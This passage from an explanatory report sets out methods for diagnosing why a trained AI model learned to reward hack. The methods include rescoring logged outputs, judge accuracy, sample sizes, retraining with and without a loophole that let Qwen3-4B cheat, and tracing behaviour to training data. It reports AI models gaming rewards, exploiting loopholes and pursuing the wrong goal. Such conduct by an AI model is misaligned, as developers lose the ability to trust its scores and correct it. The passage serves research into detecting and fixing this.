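Before rescoring the logged outputs, the investigator has to decide what counts as correct feedback, as in Shah's plan. The new scores should come from a more reliable source than the old ones, or they may repeat the same mistakes. The sample also has to be large enough to include rare bad outputs. *Countdown-Code* reports that a model can pick up reward hacking when as little as 1 percent of its fine-tuning data contains it. If 1 percent of outputs are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. With 300, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

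Automatic judges make it practical to check large samples, but they can be unreliable. In *Steering RL Training*, a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified reward hacks with 67 percent accuracy on held-out examples but only about 50 percent during training. In the perfect-labels experiment, even a perfect judge of outputs would have approved the training data, so the investigator should also check the model's reasoning if the logs include it.

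Scoring the failing output with the original reward helps developers choose a repair, though it can't reveal the cause. If the score is high, they should correct the reward before adding situations like the one where the model failed to training. If the score is low, adding those situations may be enough. If there are several reasonable ways to apply the original reward, the investigator should report the score under each.

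A low score could also mean that the system was incompetent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this in a game where a mouse should find cheese but may learn to go to a corner instead. They wrote a second reward that gave a point for reaching the corner, and used it only to score the trained policies. Policies that did badly at finding the cheese tended to do well at reaching the corner, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal.

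If the laboratory has the resources to retrain the system, it should correct the feedback, keep everything else the same, and run each version several times. In the loophole experiment, one run took about three hours on four Nvidia H200 chips, so three runs with the loophole and three without would take about 72 chip-hours, a small amount of computing by the standards of AI research. The difference between 79 percent and almost zero was also large enough to see in so few runs.

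That comparison shows that Qwen3-4B would not have learned to cheat without the loophole, but not what another model would have done with the loophole open. The investigator also has to keep the original scoring rule and change only the learner, then only the training data.

Changing the data works best when the investigator has some idea what to remove. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces TURF, a tool that traces a model's behaviour to patterns in its training data. The researchers used it on Tülu 3, a model whose developers had released all the data from its later training stages. Many unintended habits had simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation or a few narrow examples used to represent a broad idea. Others came from interactions between datasets. The researchers then changed the data in further training experiments to test whether these patterns caused the behaviour.

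The final report should give the failure rate for each combination of reward, data and learner that the laboratory tried. It should also state how many runs each rate is based on and whether the tests included situations that resemble training. Two versions of each factor make eight combinations. Running each combination three times would take 288 chip-hours in the loophole experiment, and far more with a large model, so most investigators will have to leave some combinations out and say which.

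A single label such as "outer" is appropriate only if the factors don't interact. If they do, the investigator can still report which repair helped more and which alternatives the laboratory compared.
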